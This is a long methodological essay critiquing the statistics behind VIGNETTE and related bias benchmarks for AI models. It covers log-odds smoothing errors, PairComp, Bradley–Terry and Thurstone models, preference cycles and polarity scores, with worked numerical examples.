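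A nonzero log odds score for an activity does not prove that the model is biased in that activity. Suppose a model picks men in 50% of cooking pairs and 80% of all other pairs. Men's score for cooking is about −1.39, which counts as under-selection, although cooking is the only activity in which the model picks men and women equally often.

Raj and colleagues sometimes use this statistic to draw conclusions about overall level, writing that the log odds confirm strong biases in perception, with models consistently associating older adults with difficulty and rarely seeing athletic people as struggling. The published formula cannot show a consistent association. Before the ones are added, an identity's score cannot be positive in every activity, because its rate cannot always be above its own average. If a model saw old people as struggling equally often in all 75 activities, each score would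 be close to zero. The conclusion may still be correct, but only selection frequency could support it.

### What adding 1 does

Smoothing adds a constant to each count, which prevents division by zero and keeps the logarithm finite. It makes little difference in the running example, where Model 2's score is 2.74 with smoothing and would be 2.77 without it. Both roles have 200 exposures there, so adding one to each count affects them equally.

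In VIGNETTE the two sides are very unequal, because one activity is compared with 74. Suppose an identity has 20 exposures in each activity and the model never picks it. It has no picks in 20 exposures for the activity in question and none in 1,480 elsewhere. Its score is

ln(1 ÷ 21) − ln(1 ÷ 1,481) = ln(1,481 ÷ 21) = +4.26

VIGNETTE interprets this score as strong over-selection, although the model has never selected the identity. The calculation is the same for every activity, so the identity appears favoured in all 75. An identity that the model always selects scores −4.26 in all 75 and appears disfavoured.

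The example is close to VIGNETTE's actual size. In the full set of same-activity images, each religious label is paired with 11 others in both a male and a female version, so it has 22 exposures per activity for each question.

The false signal arises because adding one pick and one non-pick moves every rate towards 50%, and moves it further when there are fewer exposures. No picks in 20 becomes one in 22, or 4.5%, while no picks in 1,480 becomes one in 1,482, or 0.07%. The smoothing creates the entire gap between these two rates, which the formula then includes in the score.

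The problem does not require an identity with no picks at all. If the model picks an identity 5% of the time everywhere, the expected counts are 1 in 20 and 74 in 1,480. The score should be zero, but it is

ln(2 ÷ 20) − ln(75 ÷ 1,407) = +0.63

With 20 exposures at a 5% selection rate, the score is still about +0.5 when averaged over chance variation in the number of picks. The error is zero at a 50% rate and negative above it. Smoothing therefore makes unpopular identities look favoured in particular activities, and popular ones disfavoured. This is especially serious in a bias test because it can hide which groups a model rejects most.

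A common significance test would not detect it. *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* gives the standard error of a smoothed log-odds ratio as the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the smoothed counts. For the identity with no picks, the smoothed counts are 1, 21, 1 and 1,481, so the standard error is 1.43. The score of +4.26 is about three standard errors from zero, so the test would count it as statistically significant.

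Raj and colleagues avoid this by testing significance with Fisher's exact test, which uses the original counts. If there are no picks at all, the test's p-value is 1, so the paper's marker for significant results would not appear. A reader who ranked identities by score and ignored the markers could still be badly misled.

### Other corrections

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial group has the outcome they are studying. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares several corrections for the relative risk, which is one rate divided by another. The same corrections can be used for odds. One adds 0.5 to each count, another adds 1, and a third adds an amount proportional to the group's size. With 20 exposures in one activity and 1,480 elsewhere, the proportional method adds 0.013 to both counts for the activity and 0.987 to both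 counts for the rest.

The table applies each correction to the example, and the last column gives an exact interval calculated from the original counts:

| Picks in the activity (of 20) | Picks elsewhere (of 1,480) | Add 1 | Add 0.5 | Add in proportion | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4.26 | +4.28 | 0 | Any value |
| 0 | 74 | −0.11 | −0.78 | −4.38 | Below +1.4 |
| 1 | 74 | +0.63 | +0.37 | 0 | −3.7 to +1.9 |

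Adding 0.5 reduces the error when the model picks the identity 5% of the time, but slightly increases the error when the model never picks that identity. A smaller constant does not help in the second case, because the same constant is still added to two groups of very different sizes.

Proportional amounts solve this problem because the score is exactly zero whenever the two rates are equal. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* uses this kind of correction on the grounds that it performs better than adding 0.5, especially when group sizes are unbalanced.

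But the proportional method exaggerates the difference when only the small group has no picks. An identity with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of getting no picks in 20 exposures, yet the method gives this ordinary result a score of −4.38, which suggests near-total exclusion. The choice of correction hardly matters when the difference is large. With 10 picks in the activity and 74 elsewhere, all three methods give about +2.9.

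Leaving out identities with no picks is a poor alternative because it may discard the strongest evidence of bias in the data. Medical researchers face a similar choice about whether to include trials in which no patient had the outcome. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes an extreme case in which a treatment effect was significant without those trials but not when the researchers included them with a correction based on group size.

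#### Priors

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an assumption about how plausible each possible rate is before seeing the data. Adding 1 to both the picks and the non-picks gives the same estimated rate as a prior under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. VIGNETTE's formula in effect applies this prior twice, once to the activity and once to all the others, as if the two rates were unrelated.

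For the identity that the model never picks, a full Bayesian analysis with these priors would give a 98.6% probability that its rate is higher in the activity than elsewhere. Zero picks in 1,480 exposures is much stronger evidence of a very low rate than zero picks in 20, so the analysis shows a difference that no pick supports. Bayesian methods are therefore not enough if the prior is a poor fit.

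A more sensible prior would assume that an identity's rate in one activity is probably close to its rate in others. For example, a tester could add ten imaginary exposures to the activity, with picks in the same proportion as elsewhere. If that proportion is 5%, the tester adds 0.5 picks and 9.5 non-picks. One pick in 20 then scores zero, no picks scores −1.13, and ten picks scores +2.33. These scores are more reasonable, but the tester has to justify the number ten, since a larger one would pull real differences further towards zero. The method also cannot score an identity with no picks anywhere.

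#### Exact intervals

An exact interval needs no added constant. It uses the method behind Fisher's test, which keeps the table's totals fixed and calculates the probability of the observed split for each possible odds ratio. The 95% interval contains the odds ratios that the test would not reject at the 5% level. Liu notes that adding 0.5 is impossible here, because the calculation requires whole numbers.

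For the identity with no picks, the interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, because there are no picks to divide between the activity and the rest. The data therefore can't show whether the identity is specialised, though they are strong evidence that the model rarely picks it. For an identity with no picks in 20 exposures for the activity and 74 in 1,480 for the rest, the interval rules out only scores above about +1.4.

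*Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that smoothing by adding 1 to each of the four counts adds four observations that never took place, which makes the interval too narrow when the sample is small. Adding 0.5 distorts the sample less, but the interval is still sensitive to the constant chosen.

The point estimate reported with an exact interval is itself biased upward. When Liu repeatedly drew samples of 100 from a population with an odds ratio of 9.33, the estimates averaged 11.15. When the true odds ratio was 1.49, they averaged 1.63. The bias is therefore larger for strong associations, where testers are most likely to quote the estimate.

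## Pairwise comparison

VIGNETTE's log-odds ratio and PairComp both keep the identity fixed, but the log-odds ratio compares activities, while PairComp compares opponents. PairComp therefore needs the result of each head-to-head contest, whereas selection frequency averages those results together.

### The win-rate matrix

Head-to-head results fit in a matrix with one row and one column for each identity. Each cell holds a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which the model picked the row's identity over the column's. Chatbot rankings start from the same kind of table. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses counts of how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's.

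| Win rate (%) of | Model 1: against A | Model 1: against B | Model 1: against C | Model 3: against A | Model 3: against B | Model 3: against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 80 | – | 80 | 20 |
| B | 20 | – | 50 | 20 | – | 80 |
| C | 20 | 50 | – | 80 | 20 | – |

Each pair of identities fills two cells that add up to 100, so three identities give three separate win rates, and VIGNETTE's 26 nationalities give 325. If an identity is compared with every other identity equally often, its selection frequency is the average of the win rates in its row.

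Model 2 needs a separate matrix for each question, because averaging all four would put 50 in every cell.

### PairComp

Raj and colleagues calculate the score of identity i with opponent j as

PairComp(i, j) = S(i against j) − S(i against all other opponents)

A positive score means the model picks i more often against j than against the rest, and a negative score means it picks i less often. In Model 1, A wins 80% against B and 80% against C, so PairComp(A, B) is 0. B wins 20% against A and 50% against C, so PairComp(B, A) is −30. In Model 3, A wins 80% against B and 20% against C, so PairComp(A, B) is +60.

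| PairComp of | Model 1 | Model 2, all questions | Model 2, "programmer" | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +60 |
| A with C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| B with A | −30 | 0 | +30 | −60 |
| B with C | +30 | 0 | −30 | +60 |
| C with A | −30 | 0 | +30 | +60 |
| C with B | +30 | 0 | −30 | −60 |

PairComp describes how an identity's results vary between opponents, not how good they are, so a score of zero does not mean that the model treats two identities alike. In Model 1, A scores zero with B at a win rate of 80%. An identity that won 99% of its comparisons against every opponent would score zero with all of them, as would one that lost 99%. When an identity's exposures are equal, its scores add up to zero, so a positive score with one opponent requires a negative score with another.

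The score is not symmetric either. A's win rate against B and B's win rate against A add up to 100%, but their baselines come from different comparisons. In Model 1, A's baseline is its 80% win rate against C, and B's is its 50% win rate against C. A wins 80 of the 100 choices between A and B, which matches its baseline, while B's 20 wins put it 30 points below its own.

Raj and colleagues describe the baseline as the rate at which the model selects i when j is absent. But another identity always takes j's place, so the baseline depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose a fourth identity, D, joins Model 1. If B beats D 80–20, B's average against its opponents other than A rises to 65% and PairComp(B, A) falls to −45. If B loses to D 20–80, that average drops to 35% and the score rises to −15. The model's choices between A and B are the same in both cases. Two benchmarks with different lists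 of identities can therefore give different PairComp scores for the same pair, even when the model's choices between the two are the same on both.

With only two identities, there are no other opponents, so the baseline is zero picks out of zero exposures. VIGNETTE's gender dimension has this problem because it contains only "man" and "woman". The benchmark's other dimensions pair men with men and women with women, so they cannot supply other opponents, and only the plain win rate can be reported for gender.

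### One strength per identity

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how far an identity's win rate should vary between strong and weak opponents, which would make PairComp easier to interpret.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and one of their examples was a tasting of roast pork from pigs on different diets. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, for chess. Each option i has a positive number wᵢ, its worth, and

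probability that i beats j = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If options i and j have worths wᵢ and wⱼ, the odds of i beating j are wᵢ to wⱼ. An option's strength is the natural logarithm of its worth, so the log odds of i beating j equal i's strength minus j's. Because only these differences affect the odds, one option's strength can be set to zero.

The formula uses the same strength value for an identity against every opponent and has no term for particular pairings, so the identity's win rate varies only with the opponent's strength.

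Fitting the model means finding the worths that make each option's expected number of picks equal its actual number. In Model 1 the totals are 160 for A and 70 each for B and C. Worths of 4, 1 and 1 reproduce them:

- **A:** 100 × 4/5 + 100 × 4/5 = 160
- **B and C:** 100 × 1/5 + 100 × 1/2 = 70

A's strength therefore exceeds the others' by ln 4, or 1.39. The fitted win rates are 80% for A against either opponent and 50% for B against C, exactly as in the data. The fitted PairComp(B, A) is 20 − 50 = −30, which also matches the observed value.

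So a model with no pairing effects can produce a score of −30. B and C both do worse against A than against each other because A is a strong opponent. A tennis player who loses more often to a champion than to club players has a negative PairComp with the champion, but this does not mean that the champion has an advantage specific to that player. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every identity scores zero or below with the strongest opponent in the pool and zero or above with the weakest.

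Raj and colleagues write in VIGNETTE's appendix that a PairComp of −0.3 for Black people paired with White people may signal racial bias, while the same score for teenagers paired with adults might reflect an expected gap in skill. On a percentage scale, −0.3 is Model 1's −30. Only the win rates show which preferences produced this score. The model could prefer White people to everyone, which would be a racial bias, but not one specific to Black people. It could even prefer Black people, since a group that wins 60% of its comparisons against White people and 90% against everyone else also scores −30.

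### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a close relative of the model in 1927. As Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, describes it, an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The impressions follow a normal distribution around a typical value, m. For two items,

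m₁ − m₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x is the win rate converted to standard deviations (0.84 for 80%), σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within the same comparison.

The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes equal spreads and zero correlation, which reduces the equation to m₁ − m₂ = 1.41x. For Model 1, Case V places A 1.19 units above B and C and reproduces all three win rates, and therefore the PairComp of −30.

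The predictions of the Bradley–Terry and Case V models seldom differ by much. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat C in 94% of comparisons, and Case V predicts 95%. Bradley preferred the 1952 Bradley–Terry model mainly because it has more extensions, including versions that allow ties.

Thurstone's version makes explicit an assumption that the other formula leaves implicit. Setting the correlation to zero means that the impression one item makes does not affect the impression made by the item beside it. Thurstone knew that this assumption can fail, since an unusually fine specimen of handwriting may make its neighbour look worse, an effect known as simultaneous contrast. He expected the effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting, and larger for lifted weights and shades of grey.

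Thurstone also applied the law to social groups. *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* describes an experiment in which several hundred students received a list of every possible pair of twenty nationalities and underlined the one in each pair that they would rather associate with. The study, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, gives the national backgrounds of 249 undergraduates. Its immediate aim was to test the method by seeing how consistent the answers of such a mixed group would be. A modern forced-choice bias test has almost the same design, with an AI model in place of the students.

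### Who seems to struggle beside whom

Raj and colleagues discuss PairComp mainly for the question of who is having difficulty with an activity. Being picked is unfavourable here, and a positive score means that the models more often pick an identity as the one struggling when it is paired with a given partner than with others. Blind people, for example, have a positive score when paired with someone who wears glasses.

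The researchers conclude that perceived struggle depends on the partner and that "bias reflects relative social status". They emphasise that the effect is one-sided. Vietnamese, Indian and Native American people seem to struggle more when paired with Westerners, but the reverse is not true. Sikhs, Muslims and Jains seem to struggle more when paired with Christians or Jews, while the dominant groups' scores hardly change.

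A simpler explanation is that each identity may have a fixed tendency to be picked as the struggling person, whoever the partner is. If the models rarely pick Americans, they must pick the other person in most pairs that include an American, which raises the rate for that person's identity.

Model 2's answers to "unfriendly" show how this produces a one-way pattern. Suppose the same counts came from a question about struggling, with A as the dominant group. The model picks A 20% of the time beside either partner, so A's PairComp is zero with both. It picks B 80% of the time beside A and 50% beside C, so PairComp(B, A) is +30. The minority groups' selection rates appear to change in the presence of the dominant group, but not the reverse. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fits these counts exactly, with A's strength ln 4 below the others'.

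Raj and colleagues also report which identities the models see as struggling overall. These results indicate where a single ranking could account for the PairComp scores:

| Seems to struggle more | Beside | How the models see the partner overall | Could one ranking explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, Indian and Native American people | Westerners | American and British people seldom struggle | Yes |
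| Sikhs, Muslims and Jains | Christians or Jews | Non-Christian religions struggle more | Yes for Christians, unclear for Jews |
| Children and adolescents | Older people | Old and middle-aged people often struggle | Probably not |
| Bald, underweight and unattractive people | Attractive people | The paper links attractiveness both to struggling and to competence | Unclear |

In the age row, Raj and colleagues found that children and adolescents seem to struggle more beside older partners. If the models readily see old people as struggling, a single ranking implies the opposite: they should pick a child as the one struggling less often beside an old person than beside a young adult. The pairing itself may cause this difference. But "older" could refer mostly to adults, whom the models may seldom see as struggling, and the result combines three models that may rank the ages differently.

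#### Testing the two explanations

Residuals from a fitted Bradley–Terry model can separate the two explanations. The tester fits one strength per identity, then subtracts each fitted win rate from the observed one. If a fixed ranking is enough to explain the win rates, the residuals will be close to zero however large the PairComp scores are. If Vietnamese people seem to struggle more beside Americans than the two strengths imply, that pair will have a positive residual.

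| | PairComp(B, A) | Fitted PairComp(B, A) | Residual for B's win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Model 2, "unfriendly" | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Model 3 | −60 | 0 | −30 |

To judge whether the residuals as a whole are larger than chance would produce, Bradley compares the observed count in each cell of the matrix with the fitted count:

X² = sum of (observed − fitted)² ÷ fitted

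For t options that are all compared with one another, this statistic has (t − 1)(t − 2) ÷ 2 degrees of freedom, the number of separate win rates minus the number of adjustable strengths. In a taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, X² was 2.00, with two degrees of freedom rather than three because one pair was never compared. Bradley therefore saw no reason to doubt the model. The statistic would have 55 degrees of freedom for VIGNETTE's 12 religions. It has none for the two genders, because a single difference in strength can always fit a single win rate.

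Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing. When it did not, the reason was often that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, which influenced people's choices whenever those products were compared. Something similar could easily happen in VIGNETTE, whose ability dimension groups wheelchair users with people with psoriasis and athletic people. A wheelchair might decide some comparisons in a way that no general ranking captures.

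Raj and colleagues did not fit such a model, but they have released their data and code. Averaging over activities would need some care because the strengths probably differ between them. For example, the tested model may select different people as struggling with chess and with rock climbing. Each pair of religions appears in 150 same-activity images, but only two of these show any given activity, one with men and one with women. A tester could fit separate strengths for each activity and then add up the residuals for each pair across all 75.

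Small residuals would not rule out every contrast effect. If showing people side by side exaggerated every difference by the same factor, the fitted strengths would be further apart but the residuals would stay at zero. In Thurstone's equation, this corresponds to a negative correlation that is the same for every pair. Detecting it would require showing each person alone and asking whether they are struggling.

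### Cycles

Assigning one strength to each identity does not fit Model 3's choices at all. Each of the three identities has 200 exposures and 100 picks per question, so their fitted strengths are equal and the predicted split is even for every pair. Every observed win rate is 30 percentage points from the prediction. Bradley's X² is 108 on one degree of freedom, above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

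PairComp is useful in this case, because its scores of +60 and −60 reveal a dependence on the opponent that overall selection frequency hides.

Adding up the log odds around a triangle is a quick check for cycles. If every identity has one strength, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because each strength is added once and subtracted once. For Model 1, the sum is 1.39 + 0 − 1.39 = 0. For Model 3, all three log odds are 1.39, and the sum is 4.16.

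Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, generalise this idea. They split any set of average pairwise results into a linear part, which one score per item can explain, and a cyclic remainder. Their tests use the squared residuals from the fitted scores, weighted by the number of comparisons. They developed the method for numerical results such as winning margins, and discuss how to extend it to comparisons that record only which item was chosen. They found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams.

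One of their results is that if the compared pairs contain no closed loop, the fit is always perfect and no test can detect a cycle. This is the case in a bias audit that compares every other group with White men but never compares those groups with one another.

Residuals also cannot show which contest causes a misfit when there are only three identities. Suppose A beats B 80–20 and both split evenly with C, so the A–B contest appears to be the source. The fitted win rates are about 70% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 60% for C over B. Every pair is off by about ten points, as in a weak cycle. A larger pool helps because each identity has many other contests from which to estimate its strength.

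#### Cycles in models' choices

Cycles are common enough in other fields that statisticians have built models for them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic component to the usual strength parameters and cites evidence of cycles in animal dominance hierarchies, competitive games and human judgments.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles in the choices of seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in a moral dilemma, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels for the options.

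Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. Any model with one score per item and independent noise has this property. In Model 3, A should beat C at least 80% of the time but does so only 20% of the time, a shortfall of 60 points. Chawla and colleagues averaged such shortfalls over all triples of items and simulated how large the average would be under a single noisy ordering.

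The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed, so neither wording nor order fully explains them. In the moral dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

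Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings, each consistent. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet showed that majority voting can produce a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. If a model ranks the options A-B-C in a third of its answers, B-C-A in another third and C-A-B in the rest, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of 67%. Thurstone had a similar worry about pooling people's judgments, and considered his law of comparative judgment safe for a group only if prejudices did not split the group "in some curious way".

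In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted the models' choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemma and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the city populations. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent confirmation of the orderings they inferred, and that noise shared between comparisons could produce similar data.

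Switching between orderings cannot explain every cycle. A single ordering can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in any mixture of orderings the three win rates add up to at most 200%. Model 3's add up to 240%, so at least some of its choices must depend on which two identities are being compared. Correlation between the two impressions, which Thurstone's equation allows and Ameli and colleagues add to the Bradley–Terry model, cannot explain Model 3's cycle either, because the item with the higher average score still wins more than half the time. A tester who finds a cycle among demographic groups could use the 200% limit to check whether switching between orderings is a possible cause.

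Even a clear cycle may not reflect conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues also found cycles in answers about city populations, which have a correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its inferred orderings and 41st in the main one. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 13.8% of the triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% on average. The model seems to have had inconsistent information about one city. In a bias test, an ambiguous picture or an unfamiliar label could have the same effect.

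Researchers who only want a ranking often treat cycles as a defect to remove. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, study AI judges that compare the answers of other models. They warn that fitting one score per model to cyclic data can distort the ranking. They reword each prompt several times, count the short cycles each version produces, and discard the versions with too many before fitting the scores. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, which has to rank the models, but in a bias test it could remove the behaviour the tester is looking for, and it would discard all of Model 3's results.

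## Polarity scores

PairComp compares an identity's results against different opponents, while the polarity score compares its results for opposite words. For a pair such as "friendly" and "unfriendly", Raj and colleagues define it as

polarity = S(favourable word) − S(unfavourable word)

The score runs from −100 to +100. It is positive when the model picks the identity more often for the favourable word.

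| | A's S for "friendly" | A's S for "unfriendly" | Polarity of A | Polarity of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 20 | +60 | −30 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The selection frequencies for each word average 50 here, so the polarity scores average zero. Model 2's scores of −30 for B and −30 for C therefore offset its +60 for A.

Splitting Model 3's results by opponent does not reveal the cycle, because A's score is 80 − 80 = 0 against B and 20 − 20 = 0 against C. The cycle is the same for both words, so the subtraction removes it.

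### What the subtraction removes

A model may often pick an identity for reasons unrelated to the word in the question, such as a striking picture or a familiar label. If it picks that identity for every word, its selection frequencies for good and bad words cancel out.

Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, built an earlier metric on the same idea. They gave models short texts that do not settle the question, such as "Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer", and asked both who was a hunter and who can never be a hunter. One version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, gave these scores, averaged over the two orders of the names:

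| | Was a hunter | Can never be a hunter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald | 0.40 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Jennifer | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.15 |

The differences between the plain and negated scores suggest that the model associates hunting with Gerald. Jennifer scores higher than Gerald on the plain question, but her score is even higher on the negated question, about who can never be a hunter. A model's score for one person should equal its score for the other person on the negated question, but across the 15 models in the study, the two differed by 0.25 to 0.63 on average.

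Those models were small, and current ones probably handle negation better, but VIGNETTE's results contain signs of the same problem. The three open models often picked attractive, handsome, Indonesian, Asian, Hindu and urban people as the ones struggling with an activity, but also favoured them for roles. A simple explanation is that the models tend to pick these labels whatever the question. They often picked Egyptian people as struggling and seldom picked them for the role, which looks more like real disfavour.

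A polarity score could test this explanation. The score would be an identity's selection frequency for "who is better at this activity" minus its frequency for "who is facing difficulty". Identities that the models pick for every question would score near zero.

Asking a question in both its original and reversed form keeps a model's tendency to agree from affecting its average score. *BiasLab* (2026) has models rate statements from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2) and flips the sign of the score when the framing is reversed. A model that agrees equally with both versions therefore averages zero. A model that always answers "neutral" also averages zero, so the framework reports the share of neutral answers as well.

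### Disparities that cancel out

A polarity score of zero may be reassuring for one use of a model but not for another. Suppose Model 1 gave the same counts for "honest" and "dishonest", and an application only asked who looks dishonest. The model would name A in 80% of A's comparisons. It would name A as honest equally often, but the application would not use that result. B and C have a different problem, because the model picks each of them only 35% of the time for either word.

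The mean of the two selection frequencies, M, keeps the information lost in the subtraction. A reader can recover the original frequencies from M and the polarity score P as M + P/2 and M − P/2.

For example, Rozado had models choose between a man and a woman for good and bad outcomes, which take the place of words here. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time for good outcomes and 48.7% for bad ones, which gives a P of +7.7 and an M of about 52.6. They therefore had a small tendency to pick the woman regardless of the outcome (2.6 points above an even split). Compared with that average, they picked her 3.9 points more often for good outcomes and 3.9 points less often for bad ones.

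Scores can also cancel out when a tester averages over several word pairs. Raj and colleagues report that models rate Christians low on morality and ability but high on sociability. A single average over all 30 pairs would obscure that pattern.

### The ceiling

M also limits how large the score can be, because neither frequency can go below 0 or above 100:

- M + P/2 ≤ 100, so P ≤ 2 × (100 − M)
- M − P/2 ≥ 0, so P ≤ 2 × M

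Both conditions must hold, so P cannot exceed 2 × min(M, 100 − M). Negative scores have the same limit with the sign reversed.

An identity that the model picks half the time overall can score +100 or −100. One that it picks 90% of the time can reach only +20, with 100% for the favourable word and 80% for the unfavourable one. The same limit applies to an identity that it picks 10% of the time.

A score of +20 can therefore result from very different behaviour. Frequencies of 60% for the favourable word and 40% for the unfavourable one show a moderate lean, while frequencies of 100% and 80% mean that the model always picks the identity for the favourable word and usually picks it for the unfavourable one too. In a ranking by polarity, identities that the model nearly always or nearly never picks end up near the middle, as if the model treated them neutrally.

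Dividing each score by its ceiling would put the scores on one scale, but the results would be unstable near the extremes. With 100 exposures per word, an identity with 100 favourable picks and 99 unfavourable ones would get the highest possible value, and an identity with 99 favourable picks and 100 unfavourable ones would get the lowest.

### Christians and the Mafia in VIGNETTE

Raj and colleagues publish tables of polarity scores for two identities, Christian and Mafia. Both tables cover morality:

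| Word pair | Christian | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Honest – dishonest | −27.3 | +30.9 |
| Honorable – dishonorable | −9.1 | +25.8 |
| Moral – immoral | −31.8 | +8.7 |
| Responsible – irresponsible | −22.7 | +16.9 |
| Trustworthy – untrustworthy | −22.7 | +32.2 |

VIGNETTE pairs Christians with 11 other religious labels, and the Mafia with other socioeconomic labels, including doctors, thugs and beggars. It never pairs Christians with the Mafia, so the scores don't show that the models judged the Mafia to be more honest.

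On words about ability, Christians score −50.0 for "creative", −31.8 for "logical", −22.7 for "practical", −13.6 for "competent" and 0.0 for "intelligent". These figures are coarse because they appear to rest on only 22 exposures per word. If the models picked someone every time, the other 11 religions must average about +4.5 for "creative", so the −50 need not reflect a strong preference for any one of them.

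The zero for "intelligent" is hard to interpret because the table leaves out the selection frequencies. The models may have picked Christians half the time for both "intelligent" and "unintelligent", or never for either. Scores further from zero are more informative because the ceiling limits the possible values of M. A score of −50 is possible only if M is between 25 and 75.

The Mafia's status scores are +65.7 for "influential", +57.8 for "superior", +51.3 for "successful", +38.1 for "important" and +9.9 for "wealthy", but −10.0 for "respected", whose opposite is "disreputable". These scores fit the popular image of the Mafia as a powerful group with a bad reputation, but the positive morality scores do not, and Raj and colleagues call the combination surprising. A general tendency to pick the Mafia cannot explain it, because the subtraction would have removed that effect.

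### Which word counts as favourable

The sign of a polarity score depends on which word the tester treats as favourable. VIGNETTE lists its terms in "high valence" and "low valence" columns, and most of the assignments are obvious. For politics, however, the high column contains "traditional" (opposite "modern") and "narrow-minded" (opposite "open-minded"). An identity that the model always picks as open-minded and never as narrow-minded would therefore score −100, which under the paper's general rule is a bias towards unfavourable traits.

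The psychology behind the list probably explains this. Raj and colleagues took their terms from the spontaneous stereotype content model of Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, which treats a stereotype's valence (how positive it is) and direction (which end of a scale it belongs to) as separate properties. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) explains that the two often go together. For example, "educated" is both the high end of ability and the more positive word. For political and religious beliefs, however, Nicolas and Caliskan use "high" to mean conservative or religious, and they call the choice of end arbitrary.

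VIGNETTE's column seems to record direction for the politics pairs and valence for most of the others. The politics scores can still measure how strongly the model associates an identity with conservatism, but they should not be included in an average of favourable and unfavourable traits. VIGNETTE's listing of "dominant" as the high opposite of "submissive" is also doubtful, since Nicolas and Caliskan note that high assertiveness can come across as aggressiveness.

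Rating each word for valence is a more transparent way to assign the poles. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), which tests vision-language models for bias, gives mean ratings for its trait words, from −2.80 for "racist" to +2.26 for "sincere". "Open-minded" is rated +2.10, which would put it at the favourable end. The ratings also show whether two opposites are about equally strong, as "polite" (+2.22) and "rude" (−2.34) are.

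Ratings of single words can still mislead, because a word's meaning depends on the question. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reproduces examples from BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that pairs negative questions with non-negative ones. In one pair, the questions are who is HIV positive and who is likely HIV negative, so "positive" is the unfavourable term.

The wording of the opposite also affects the score. Li and colleagues found that models often failed to distinguish "is" from "isn't", but performed better with antonyms and with "never". In 18 of VIGNETTE's 30 pairs, the unfavourable word is the favourable one with a negative prefix, as in "likable" and "unlikable". A model that missed the prefix would pick the same person for both words, and the pair would score zero. Words with different roots, such as "funny" and "boring", avoid this risk but are less exact opposites.

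A list of trait pairs can also leave out the stereotypes that matter most for some groups. Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. Warmth and competence, the two dimensions psychologists have studied most, covered only 54% to 63% of the answers, while all 14 dimensions together covered about 90%. Of the dimensions with a high and a low end, health had the most negative average in all three models. VIGNETTE's trait questions include no pair about health, so its polarity scores would miss a tendency to describe a group as sickly.

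### One face and two words

In StylisticBias, the model chooses between two opposite words for one person. Kolli and colleagues call the share of favourable answers the preference score, φ. Choosing one word means rejecting the other, so the polarity score would be φ − (1 − φ), or 2φ − 1. It contains the same information as φ, and its maximum is always 100 points because the two words' selection frequencies always average 50%.

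A model cannot pick the same person for every word in this design, but it can pick the same word for every person. If it calls nearly everyone competent, a high φ says little about any one group. Kolli and colleagues therefore also measure how much φ changes after a single visual edit:

shift = φ(edited image) − φ(original image)

The researchers generated 500 faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type. They then used an image-editing model to make about 50 versions of each face, changing one attribute at a time, such as hair, glasses or clothing. This produced about 25,000 images, and they tested six open models on 15,726 of them. Each model answered about 4.7 million questions.

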